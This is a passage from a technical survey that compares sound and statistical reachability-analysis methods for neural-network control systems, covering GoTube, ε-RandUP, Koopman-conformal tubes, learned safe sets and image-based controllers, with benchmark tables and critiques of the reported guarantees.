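GoTube's developers had earlier built LRT-NG, a sound tool that encloses the states at each moment using an ellipsoid and a ball around a central trajectory. *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues, 2020) compares it with its predecessor, LRT, and with two established sound tools for differential equations, Flow\* and CAPD. Because all four are sound, one can rank their enclosures by volume without knowing the true set.

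The nine benchmarks had 2 to 17 state variables. LRT-NG had the smallest average volume over the run on six of them and Flow\* on the other three. On a quadcopter with 17 variables, the average volume was $9.3 \times 10^{-56}$ for LRT-NG and $1.7 \times 10^{-31}$ for CAPD, which corresponds to a CAPD set about 27 times as wide per axis. LRT-NG was moderately faster than Flow\*, and CAPD was much faster than both.

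Rankings like this can depend on the size of the initial set. On a model of a heart cell, LRT-NG produced the tightest tube when the starting states were within 0.0001 of the centre. When the radius was ten times as large, LRT-NG's tube blew up first, followed by CAPD's, while Flow\*'s stayed tight to the end.

In 2021 Gruenbacher and colleagues ran GoTube on seven of these benchmarks with the tightness setting $\mu = 1.1$. The table compares GoTube's average volume at 99 percent confidence with the smallest volume from any sound tool. The last column is the $n$-th root of the volume ratio, so a value below 1 means GoTube's set was narrower.

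| Benchmark | State variables | Smallest sound volume | GoTube | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (chemical reaction) | 2 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow\*) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow\*) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 |
| Heart cell | 2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 |
| Dubins car | 3 | 0.045 (Flow\*) | 0.026 | 0.83 |
| Robot arm | 4 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 |
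| Cart-pole, LTC network | 12 | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.47 |
| Cart-pole, CT-RNN | 12 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 0.29 |

GoTube had no consistent advantage on the five systems without a neural network. Its sets were clearly narrower only on the car, and on the heart cell they were more than three times as wide as LRT-NG's. One likely reason is that GoTube uses balls, which fit long, thin sets less closely than ellipsoids do. An ellipse ten times as long as it is wide has a tenth of the area of the smallest circle around it.

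On the two cart-poles, GoTube's volumes were thousands to millions of times smaller, but its sets were about two to three and a half times narrower per axis. Only four of the twelve state variables describe the cart and pole. The other eight describe the recurrent network's internal state, which a limit on the cart or pole doesn't involve. A tool could therefore have a much larger volume than GoTube without being worse at proving that the pole stays upright. The runs were also short, at 0.35 s for the LTC network and 1 s for the CT-RNN, and the starting states were within 0.0001 of the centre.

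The sound tools guarantee that their sets contain every trajectory, while GoTube guarantees this with 99 percent confidence at each time step, based on estimated slopes. There is no computed reference set to check whether GoTube's smaller tubes leave out any reachable states. Gruenbacher and colleagues plotted sample trajectories inside some of the tubes, which can reveal a large error but not a small missing region.

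Small differences between the volumes also mean little. For the CT-RNN, GoTube's volume was $9.9 \times 10^{-34}$ at 90 percent confidence and $8.8 \times 10^{-34}$ in a separate experiment at 95 percent. Higher confidence should not make a tube smaller, so the difference presumably comes from the random samples. The 2021 results also appear to contain a copying error. They give LRT a volume of $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ on the Van der Pol oscillator, but the 2020 paper gives $3.7 \times 10^{-3}$ at best, about ten times as much. The table above is unaffected because Flow\* matches the lower figure.

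GoTube's advantage was clearest on longer runs. When Gruenbacher and colleagues extended both cart-pole runs to 10 s, the enclosures from all four sound tools blew up, while GoTube still returned a finite tube. Its average volume for the CT-RNN rose to $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$, making the tube about 15 times as wide per axis as the 1 s tube. With no sound enclosure for comparison, the experiment doesn't show how close GoTube's tube was to the true set.

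With $\mu = 1.1$, GoTube's ball is at most 10 percent wider than the smallest ball with the same centre that contains every trajectory, because the largest distance among the samples can't exceed the largest true distance. But the reachable set may fill very little of even that smallest ball. Gruenbacher and colleagues had already pointed out that the method GoTube builds on converges to the smallest ellipsoid around the reachable set, not to the set itself.

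Users can reduce the excess by allowing more computing time. On a recurrent network with 16 state variables, the loosest setting gave roughly 80 times the volume of the tightest, which corresponds to a radius only about 30 percent larger. The tightest tubes took more than an hour to compute, and several hours for one of the other systems. A 40 s tube for the car took one hour at 99 percent confidence with $\mu = 1.1$, but the volume comparison used a shorter run of 15 s.

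### Padded hulls against ReachLP and ReachSDP

A convex hull of simulated end states can follow the shape of the reachable set more closely than a ball. ε-RandUP pads such a hull, and in 2021 its developers compared it with two sound tools, ReachSDP and ReachLP, on a neural controller. ReachSDP replaces the network with quadratic constraints and solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, while ReachLP solves simpler linear programs. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) describes ReachLP as faster and more scalable but less tight.

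*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* reports that ε-RandUP was "more accurate and significantly faster than prior work" on this task. It also finds that, in practice, a ball around the samples, as in GoTube, is looser than their hull. The comparison covers only linear plants, an easy class, because ReachSDP cannot handle others. It also excludes the tools that compete in ARCH-COMP.

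The guarantees are more similar here than in most such comparisons, because ε-RandUP is designed to contain every reachable state with a stated probability, given the limit $L$ on how far apart neighbouring trajectories can move. Every sample is a reachable state, so the padded set extends at most ε beyond the convex hull of the true set. This bound holds for any number of samples, and only containment is uncertain.

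*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* gives a formula for the probability that containment fails. For a disc of starting states with radius 1, $L = 1$ and a padding of 0.1, about 14,500 uniform samples bring this probability down to one in a million. Sampling only the edge of the disc reduces the number to about 1,100, but this works only if the edge of the initial set maps to the edge of the reachable set. With fewer samples or an underestimated $L$, the result looks just as tight but has no proven probability of containing the true set.

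Where the convex hull of the true reachable set can't be computed, the paper recommends ε-RandUP as a baseline for checking other methods offline. This is reasonable for checking sound tools, because the comparison shows roughly how much extra space they include, but it would be circular for judging another sampled hull, since both would tend to miss the same rare end states.

Zhang and colleagues' tool DeepNNC sets an error tolerance for each variable in advance. It searches the initial set for the smallest and largest value of each variable at a given time and stops when the remaining uncertainty is below the tolerance. They report that it was on average 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock, all of which are based on Taylor models. But each bound can be off by the tolerance in either direction, so the interval can be slightly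 too narrow. The search also relies on estimated local slopes, and if an estimate is too low, the error can exceed the tolerance.

### The Koopman-conformal method

The most recent direct comparisons are in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators with Conformal Coverage* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026). Their method trains a network to map the state to a longer vector whose motion is approximately linear, which is the idea behind Koopman operators. It computes a sound enclosure for this linear surrogate, maps the enclosure back to the original state space and adds a conformal margin for the surrogate's errors. The controller follows a planned path, called a reference trajectory. The margin can be calibrated for one path, or for a distribution of paths so that it can be reused.

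One of the competing methods bounds the loop directly with neural network verification tools, without statistics. Nath and colleagues abbreviate it as NNV, but it is not the competition tool of that name. The table gives average log-volumes, so lower values mean smaller sets.

| System | State variables | Verification alone | Koopman, one path | Koopman, reusable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | −3.98 in 52 s | −11.54 in 0.32 s | −8.69 |
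| Planar quadcopter | 6 | −18.71 in 60 s | −21.49 in 0.40 s | −5.33 |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | −30.32 in 2,153 s | −42.95 in 0.68 s | −35.28 |

If the logarithms are natural, the sound sets for the unicycle were 12 times as wide per axis as the Koopman sets for a single path, and the ratio was 1.6 for the planar quadcopter and 2.9 for the 3D quadcopter. The Koopman method was also about 150 to 3,200 times faster, not counting the time to train the surrogate.

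The reusable margin changed which method gave the tighter sets on one of the three systems, the planar quadcopter. With the margin, the Koopman sets there were about nine times as wide per axis as those from verification alone. Verification is slower, but it is sound, so its sets also have the stronger guarantee. On the other two systems, the Koopman sets were still narrower with the margin.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than the paper's 99 percent may suggest. Nath and colleagues calibrated each margin on 100 runs, and at this size the conformal rule picks the largest of the 100 errors. The 99 percent is an average over repeated calibrations. A single set of 100 runs supports a miss probability of at most about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, or about 13 percent if the chance that the bound fails is limited to $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The sound sets allow no misses, but only for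 the equations used to compute them.

The comparison with Hashemi and colleagues' surrogate method is more even, because both methods combine a surrogate with a conformal margin and so support the same kind of claim. On the 3D quadcopter, the average log-volume was −23.35 for their method and −40.66 for the Koopman method. Their sets were therefore larger by a factor of 33 million in volume, or 4.2 per axis, with most of the extra width in the drone's attitude and velocity. The main results give −42.95 instead of −40.66 for the same system, but this difference is a factor of 10 in volume, or 1.2 per axis, which is too small to affect the ranking.

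Nath and colleagues compare coverage instead of volume when they test their method against pure conformal prediction, which adds a margin without a sound enclosure of a surrogate. They report that the pure method fell up to 5 percentage points short of its target with 1,000 samples, while theirs contained every test run at all calibration sizes. If all 1,000 samples were used for calibration with a 95 percent target, coverage would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so random variation in the calibration runs would almost never produce a 5-point gap. A small number of test runs or a mismatch between calibration and test runs is a more likely cause.

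A set calibrated to 99 percent coverage that contains 100 percent of test runs may be larger than it needs to be, so full coverage is not an advantage in itself. Showing which method was tighter would require comparing the sets' volumes at equal coverage.

None of these experiments computed the true reachable set. They used test runs instead, which measure how often a trajectory leaves the computed set but not how much of that set no trajectory can reach. On a simulated swimming robot with 28 state variables, 99.5 percent of test runs stayed inside the Koopman sets, compared with a target of 95 percent. The average log-volume was 32.6, which corresponds to a width of about 3.2 per variable. For a joint angle in radians, that would be about half a turn, though velocities may account for much of the average.

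## How many state variables each approach has handled

Sound methods have handled systems with more state variables than statistical methods have. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) computes enclosures for a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 variables in total, and the GPU tool by Shen and Chou does so for six coupled quadrotors with 72 in total. Among statistical methods, the Koopman-conformal study reached 28 variables with a swimming robot, and Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh reached 27 with a vehicle powertrain in *PCA-DDReach* (2025).

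The lower dimensions in published statistical studies mostly reflect the researchers' choice of examples, not a limit of the methods. The number of runs in a holdout test doesn't depend on the dimension. Shen and Chou simulated their own 72-variable swarm 100,000 times in 2.2 s to provide a comparison for their sets. For a miss probability of 1 percent, 1,375 such runs would be enough to test a finished tube.

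The table also lists the network, the length of the run and the starting states. One row comes from *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025), which verifies a quadcopter that follows a path from a much larger planning network. Network sizes are given as hidden layers times neurons, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| System | State variables | Neural network | Run | Starting states | Effort | Guarantee |
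|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition quadrotor (CORA, 2026) | 12 | 3 × 64 controller | 5 s, 50 control steps | Six variables uncertain, six at zero | 33 s | Every trajectory |
| Quadcopter on a fixed path (Nath and colleagues) | 12 | 2 × 8 controller | 5 s, 100 steps | Box around one state, in four parts | 2,153 s | Every trajectory |
| Ten-joint arm (Shen and Chou) | 40 | None described | 1 s, 100 steps | Joint velocities within ±0.1 rad/s | 0.05 to 0.39 s | Every trajectory |
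| Six coupled quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 | None described | 2 s, 100 steps | Positions and velocities within ±0.05 | 0.20 s | Every trajectory |
| Platoon of 50 vehicles | 200 | Lead vehicle only | 1.5 s | Very small box | – | Every trajectory |
| Three cars (Lin and Bansal) | 9 | Learned value function | – | The whole learned safe set | 3.7 million runs | Miss probability 0.00026 |
| Quadcopter with noise (Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) | 12 | Benchmark controller | 5 s, 100 steps | Six variables within ±0.2, six at zero | 160 s, plus 124 min of training | 99.99% of runs |
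| Powertrain with noise (Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) | 27 | None described | 2 s, 4,000 steps | Large set from an older study | About 400 s, plus training | 95% of runs |

### Why a large dimension can be easy

If six quadrotors fly without influencing each other, their joint reachable set is the product of six 12-variable sets, which a tool can compute separately. The 72-variable problem then takes six times as long as the 12-variable one, instead of exponentially longer. In Shen and Chou's swarm, spring-like forces pull each drone towards the centre of the swarm, so computing the sets separately is no longer exact. The coupling is still loose. If the centre is the average position, moving one drone by 6 cm shifts the point that attracts the other five by only 1 cm.

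The platoon has a similar structure, with 50 vehicles of four variables each. Like immrax with boxes, the interval method simulates a single system of bounds, here with 400 variables. Bounding the neural network doesn't get harder as the platoon grows, because only the lead vehicle has one. With CROWN, this step takes time proportional to $k^2M^3$ for a network with $k$ layers of $M$ neurons.

Interval bounds are quick to compute, and combining several of them can remove much of the error. The platoon study illustrates this with the function

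$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big((x_1+x_2)^2,\; x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2\big)$$

for $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Plain interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the first output and a range 10 percent too wide for the second. A bound that uses derivatives and starts from a corner of the box gives the second range exactly, but makes the first one seven times too wide. Intersecting the two results gives the exact range for both outputs, and the whole calculation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

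The size of the starting box matters more than the number of variables. If a box has width $w$, an interval bound exceeds the true range by at most $\beta w^\alpha$ for some constant $\beta$, where $\alpha$ is 1 for plain interval arithmetic and 2 for bounds based on derivatives. With $\alpha = 2$, making the box 100 times narrower reduces the excess by a factor of 10,000, or by a factor of 100 relative to the box's width. For a small enough box, the analysis is hardly more difficult than a single simulation. The platoon starts in a very small box and runs for only 1.5 s, so the bounds have little time to grow. It is unclear whether the same method could enclose 50 vehicles whose starting positions are uncertain by several metres.

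The competition's CartPole benchmark has only four state variables, but no sound tool has verified it on the full initial set. Its network acts 500 times and its target is narrow, which makes it hard to verify despite its low dimension.

The number of variables that are uncertain at the start is a somewhat better measure. It is 6 of 12 for the competition's quadrotor, 36 of 72 for the swarm and 10 of 40 for the arm. Splitting the arm's initial set in half along every uncertain axis would produce 1,024 pieces, while splitting it along all 40 axes would produce about a trillion.

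### The swarm and the arm

Going from one quadrotor to six raised Shen and Chou's computation time from 0.14 to 0.20 s. The memory for each set grows with the square of the dimension, a 36-fold increase here, but the GPU runs most of the additional operations in parallel. Simulating 100,000 runs took 0.26 s for one quadrotor and 2.2 s for six, so the sound analysis of six quadrotors was 11 times as fast as this very dense sampling.

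The computed position ranges of the swarm were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones. Extremes that the sampling missed probably account for little of this difference. If a drone's position after 2 s were its starting position plus twice its starting velocity, 100,000 random runs would typically come within half a percent of the true extreme. The coupling and the drone's rotation also affect its position, but a single position still depends mainly on a few of the 72 variables.

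The arm's sets were looser, although the arm has fewer variables and its run is half as long. Without splitting, the computed ranges for the tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the sampled ranges in the two directions. Splitting into 512 pieces reduced these factors to 1.53 and 1.44. The looseness fits the arm's structure, because every joint moves all the joints beyond it, so the tip's position depends on all ten angles. Ten angles and ten velocities are enough to describe the arm's motion, so the other 20 of its 40 variables are presumably derived from these.

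Neither experiment is clearly a neural control problem. Shen and Chou give the swarm 18 control inputs, three per drone, but don't describe a network that computes them. The results show that a Taylor model with a fixed number of terms scales well to 72 variables, but not how fast the reachable sets would grow if a neural controller took all 72 as input and updated its output every few hundredths of a second.

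The comparisons between DiffReach and other tools also used smaller systems, and none used the 72-variable swarm. The comparison with CROWN used a neural network that predicts the next state, with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random, untrained weights. Over 10 steps and 128 initial sets, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN, and its sets had similar volumes. CROWN's sets were slightly smaller because it bounded all the steps together. The comparison with immrax used a single quadrotor.

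### Conformal tubes for a quadcopter and a powertrain

Hashemi and colleagues (2024) analysed a quadcopter that a neural network keeps hovering at a set height. The model resembles the competition's quadrotor, with the same twelve variables, six of which start at zero, but it adds Gaussian noise to every equation. The surrogate network takes the starting state and returns all twelve variables at 100 time steps, or 1,200 numbers in total. Training it used 40,000 runs and took about two hours. Computing the tube took 160 s, and a further 20,000 runs were used to set the conformal margin.

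CORA takes 33 s on the competition's version, so the statistical method was slower here, even excluding training time. The noise, initial sets and computers differ, but the comparison shows that a sampling method isn't automatically fast.

The claimed coverage is 99.99 percent, but the 20,000 calibration runs support that figure only as an average over repeated calibrations. For a single calibration with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, they support about 99.92 percent coverage. An earlier version of the method, which set a separate margin for every variable and time step, would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs to claim 99.99 percent. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the tube.

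The tube seems to have a lot of slack. In one experiment, Hashemi and colleagues multiplied the covariance of the noise in the test environment by 2.2 without widening the conformal margin to match. The surrogate's error then exceeded the margin in about half of the runs, yet all 10,000 test trajectories stayed inside the tube. The surrogate's enclosure must therefore have been much larger than the set of states it predicts, most likely because the network's size required approximate star sets.

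*PCA-DDReach* replaces the large surrogate with many small ones. Each predicts the state at one time step directly from the starting state, so errors don't accumulate from step to step. For the same quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues trained 100 networks with 24 hidden neurons each. These networks are small enough to analyze exactly with star sets, which took an average of 1.4 s per network.

The new version also changes the shape of the margin. The 2024 version pads the tube with a box whose sides are parallel to the state axes. The new version uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the surrogate's errors vary most, then rotates the box to match. For example, if the errors in angle and velocity lie in a band along the diagonal, 2.8 units long and 0.2 wide, a rotated box around it has an area of 0.56, compared with 4.5 for an upright box. The new version also centres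 the box on the average error, which helps if the surrogate consistently predicts too high or too low.

This approach can also handle longer runs. A second quadcopter experiment samples the state 1,000 times per second for 5 s and covers the last 4,501 steps at 99.99 percent. Hashemi and colleagues trained only 451 networks and averaged neighbouring ones for the steps in between. They calibrated the margin on the averaged networks, so it also covers the error from averaging. Each set took 0.03 s to compute, for a total of a little over two minutes, and the margin took about as long.

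The 27-variable powertrain switches between three modes of operation, and small disturbances noticeably change the speed of its last rotating mass. Hashemi and colleagues used 10,000 runs to train 400 networks and another 10,000 for calibration. They allowed for a difference of up to 4 percentage points between simulated and real probabilities, which covers noise with a 20 percent larger covariance. To reach 95 percent on the real system, they needed 99 percent in simulation, so they took the margin from the 9,902nd of the 10,000 ranked errors. They could not use exact star sets because the initial set is large and has too many dimensions to split. Dimension therefore affects this statistical method through its sound step.

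### Learned safe sets for cars and rockets

Lin and Bansal look for the states from which some controller could keep the system safe, rather than the states that a given controller reaches from a given initial set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds these safe states with a value function $V(x)$. For a collision problem, $V(x)$ is the smallest distance to a collision over the whole run from $x$ under the best possible control. States with $V(x) > 0$ are safe, and the function also determines the controller, which steers towards higher values.

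Computing $V$ normally requires solving a partial differential equation on a grid, which becomes intractable beyond about five variables. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), Lin and Bansal used a grid with 101 points per axis, or about a million points in total, for a single car with three variables. At the same resolution, their six-variable rocket would need about a trillion points, and their nine-variable system of three cars would need about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$, which would take up almost nine exabytes at eight bytes per point.

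They therefore used DeepReach, a tool that trains a neural network to approximate the value function. The approximation can wrongly classify unsafe states as safe, and sampling corrects this:

1. Sample states that the network classifies as safe and simulate each one under the learned controller.
2. If some runs collide, find the highest learned value among their starting states and keep only states with values above it.
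3. Repeat until a whole batch is free of collisions.

A batch has 75,683 runs, about twice as many as a holdout test would need for a miss probability of 0.001 and $\delta = 10^{-16}$. The procedure usually ends after three or four rounds. For the three cars, it removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. About five of a million new samples from the remaining set led to a collision, far fewer than the bound allows.

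The method discards many safe states because a single collision raises the threshold everywhere. In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal allow some collisions, which weakens the bound. For the cars, this increased the assured volume from 0.56 to 0.81 and lowered the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999 to 99.974 percent. A rocket that must also avoid no-go zones was harder, even though it has three fewer variables than the cars. No part of its learned set met a 99.99 percent target until Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, which raised the assured volume from 0 to 0.19. The quality of the learned function limited the rocket result, rather than the number of variables.

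A nine-variable problem can thus be harder than one with 27 or 72, since the analysis covers a large part of the state space instead of a small box. The guarantee is also different, because it applies to a random starting state in the recovered set and gives no tube around the trajectories. It assumes no disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. The sampling step is still an ordinary test of a fixed controller, because every simulated run uses the learned one. If the best possible controller can't avoid a collision from some state, the learned one can't either, so the bound on the learned controller's failures also bounds the share of truly unsafe states.

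### Network size as a second axis

A larger network only slows down each simulation, but it affects sound tools more. Nath and colleagues say the practical limit for neural controllers is a few hundred neurons. This roughly agrees with the competition, where several tools verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller. Nath and colleagues also tested a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The sets computed for it grew without bound, while the simulated trajectories stayed close together.

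Modern motion planners such as diffusion models and vision-language models, which turn an image or a written instruction into a path, often have millions of parameters. Nath and colleagues avoid analysing them by taking a path from the planner, holding it fixed, and training a small network to follow it. This tracking controller has two hidden layers of 8 neurons, and its input is the difference between the current state and the next few points on the path.

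The verifier then treats all 100 time steps as one large function of the starting state and the disturbances, and bounds it all at once. This avoids adding a new enclosure error at each step, but takes longer. Verification took 101 s for a unicycle, 123 s for a planar quadcopter and 2,153 s for the twelve-variable quadcopter. The Koopman-conformal study also reports 2,153 s as the time for verification alone, so this is apparently the same result.

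If the tube avoids all obstacles and ends at the goal, the path goes into a library. During operation, the vehicle follows the library path most similar to the one the planner proposes. When the tracking controller followed paths from a vision-language model directly, only 16 percent of 50 runs were safe, whereas the verified paths are safe from every state in the certified box.

The planner itself is unverified, because the verifier analyses only a 16-neuron network following a fixed path. The certificate would be the same if a person had drawn the path. The result therefore doesn't extend sound reachability to controllers with millions of parameters. If the planner revised its path during the run, it would be part of the feedback loop, and the verifier would have to bound how the path changes with the state.

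Nath and colleagues also use the planar quadcopter to argue against sampling. A million simulations of one path found only seven collisions, while the enclosure overlapped the obstacle straight away. At that collision rate, a statistical test with 1,375 runs would find no collisions 99 percent of the time, and its guarantee that the collision probability is at most 1 percent would be true even though collisions can happen. But the overlap is weaker evidence than Nath and colleagues suggest, because a loose enclosure can also overlap an obstacle that no trajectory reaches, and the simulations were needed to confirm that collisions could occur.

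### Why some systems have only a statistical result

The number of state variables is rarely the main obstacle for sound methods. For the quadcopter and the powertrain in Hashemi and colleagues' studies, the main obstacle is Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so no bounded set can contain every trajectory. Sound tools have verified a very similar twelve-variable quadrotor without noise, and the powertrain and its initial set come from a 2012 paper by Althoff and Krogh on set-based reachability analysis.

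A sound tool could cut off the noise and treat it as a bounded disturbance. For the quadcopter, cutting off each of the 1,200 noise terms at 5.4 standard deviations would exclude less than 0.01 percent of runs. But the enclosure would probably be far too large, because it has to allow for the worst noise at every step. On a variable that the controller doesn't correct, the worst noise over 100 steps could add up to 540 standard deviations, whereas random noise mostly cancels out and its sum stays below 40 in 99.99 percent of runs. Conformal methods benefit from this cancellation because they work with whole simulated runs.

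Some systems have no equations that a sound tool could use. Hashemi and colleagues mention simulators with lookup tables and proprietary components, and the swimming robot with 28 variables is probably one of these systems. Shen and Chou list contact between objects among the open problems for their tool. For a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, they trained a neural network on simulator data and computed enclosures for the network. That problem has only five variables, and the guarantee applies to the learned model rather than to the simulator or the robot.

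For the learned safe sets, the grid is too large. Lin and Bansal show that knowing the exact worst error of the learned value function would give a safe set with no exceptions, but finding that error is a hard optimisation problem. They used sampling instead because both the value function and the outcome of a run depend on the starting state in complicated, non-convex ways.

In the remaining benchmark, CartPole, the equations are known, the network is small and there is no noise. Researchers have applied sound tools to it, but the enclosures were too loose.

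## Controllers that read camera images

In all twelve benchmarks of ARCH-COMP's neural control category, the network reads the state directly, as at most a dozen numbers, so the competition provides no evidence on controllers that read camera images. Other researchers have studied such controllers in small simulated tasks, such as keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway or braking before an obstacle. These tasks have two to four state variables, but the network's input can have thousands of pixel values.

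### The missing equation

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one control step as

$$x_{k+1} = D\big(x_k,\, C(P(x_k, e_k))\big).$$

The camera $P$ turns the state $x_k$ and the environment $e_k$, such as lighting and weather, into an image. The controller $C$ turns the image into a command, and $D$ updates the plant's state. An analyst knows $C$ and $D$ but usually has no equation for $P$.

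A sound tool has to bound the controller's command for every image the camera could record from a given box of states. It can't let each pixel vary freely, because the set of images would then include random noise and pictures of anything. Splitting that set doesn't help, since halving the range of every value in a 32 × 32 colour image would make $2^{3072}$ pieces. The tool therefore needs a model of the camera, and its proof holds only for the images that model can produce.

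For simple scenes, people can write the model by hand, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry did for a landing aircraft with an exact formula from state to pixels. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) object in *Bridging Dimensions* that such a formula takes a lot of work and that every new system needs its own. Most later work has used learned models instead.

### Learned image generators

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced a taxiing aircraft's camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent variables, which represent everything else that changes the image, such as whether a dash of the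 centreline is in view.

The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two can be joined into one network that maps four numbers to a steering command. Existing sound tools can analyse it. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into cells, bounded the steering command in each cell for all allowed latent values, and computed which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds.

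To make the analysis feasible, the images were shrunk from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones, or from 216,000 values to 128. The generator was trained on 10,000 images of a 200 m stretch of runway from the flight simulator X-Plane, so even a perfect generator would reproduce simulated images rather than those from a camera on a real aircraft.

A generator that omits difficult images makes the proof easier and less informative. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how close the generator can come to each training image. This helps detect a poor generator, and one of their simplified versions showed too little variety. But a small distance in pixels doesn't bound the difference in steering, and the check covers only the sampled images.

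### Composition and unrolling

The aircraft analysis includes unreachable states for two reasons. It passes on only the range of the steering command, which loses the link between command and state, and it rounds the result outward to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by composing the networks with the plant, so that the tool bounds the next state directly. They reduced the second by unrolling, which chains two or three control steps into one larger network and rounds only at the end.

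On the aircraft, the set of states reachable in the long run shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition and to 240 with two-step unrolling. But two-step unrolling took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for composition alone.

Cai and colleagues' second example was a car that has to stop before an obstacle. Its controller takes 32 × 32 images and issues commands 20 times a second. The only state variables are distance and speed. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Without unrolling, they could not prove any cell safe.

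The slowest, most distant cell shows why. A car moving at 0.3 m/s stops within 3 cm, because it decelerates even with the brakes off. But after one step of 0.05 s it may still be moving, so the analysis includes the whole slowest speed range again. The car may also have crossed into the next distance cell by a centimetre, so the analysis includes all 0.6 m of that cell. After 99 repetitions, the computed set reaches the obstacle.

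Three-step unrolling proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided. Controllers that issued commands less often braked slightly worse but were easier to verify, because the state moved further relative to the cell size in each step. At 5 commands a second, only 348 cells remained undecided.

### The braking benchmark in 2026

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided every cell of the greyscale benchmark at the original 20 commands a second. They first simulated each cell to find collisions, then computed enclosures forward in time and split the cells that remained undecided. For the hardest cells, they also worked backward from the obstacle. If the forward enclosure at some moment doesn't overlap the states from which a collision is still possible, the cell is safe.

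The backward step settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells, while unrolling settled three. The table compares the results; those for Cai and colleagues use three-step unrolling.

| Braking system | Study | Safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 per second | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | – |
| Grey, 10 per second | Cai and colleagues | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 | 374 |
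| Grey, 5 per second | Cai and colleagues | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 | – |
| Colour, 10 per second | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Grey, 20 per second | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, 20 per second | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues list the 374 hours with the result for 20 per second, but Cai and colleagues report that time for 10 per second. The controller has little effect on the number of collisions. Even at full braking, the car needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s, and around 3,200 of the cells contain states from which no controller could avoid the obstacle.

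The complete greyscale result relies on an image generator that models the camera poorly. On frames that were not in its training data, the generator scores 0.449 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images. It reproduces the scene's average brightness but not its structure.

The analysis by Cai and colleagues also covers little more than one image per distance. They describe the generator's four latent variables as standard normal, but let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. In random draws, all four fall in that range about four times in a billion. Akinwande and colleagues used the same generator, presumably with the same range.

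The colour version uses a world model, a network trained to predict what a sensor would observe. Its latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions. The analysis lets these conditions change at every control step, which is harsher than real weather. The world model has 29,000 parameters and scores 0.823 for similarity, compared with 0.489 for a GAN with 3.9 million parameters.

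Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the attention layers that estimate distance in the original controller with a smaller convolutional network. Attention layers relate every part of an image to every other part and are hard to bound. Within 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 10 cells with the attention layers and 120 with the smaller network. The smaller network is less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m instead of 0.17 m. The 4,677 safe cells were found with the smaller network, so they don't show that the original controller is safe in those cells.

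### Deterministic world models

Latent variables widen the set of images a sound tool has to cover. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes them, so that each state produces exactly one image. The paper's pendulum, cart-pole and mountain car come from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. Removing the latent variables is reasonable there because Gym always draws the same image for a given state. Images from a real camera also vary with lighting, which a deterministic model would leave out.

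They trained each model on 10,000 pairs of states and 96 × 96 grey images, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{ctrl}}.$$

The first term penalizes differences between the real and the generated image, with extra weight on dark pixels, which usually show the moving object. The second term penalizes differences between the commands the controller computes from the two images. The second term makes the model more accurate for the controller under test, but a different controller may need a new model.

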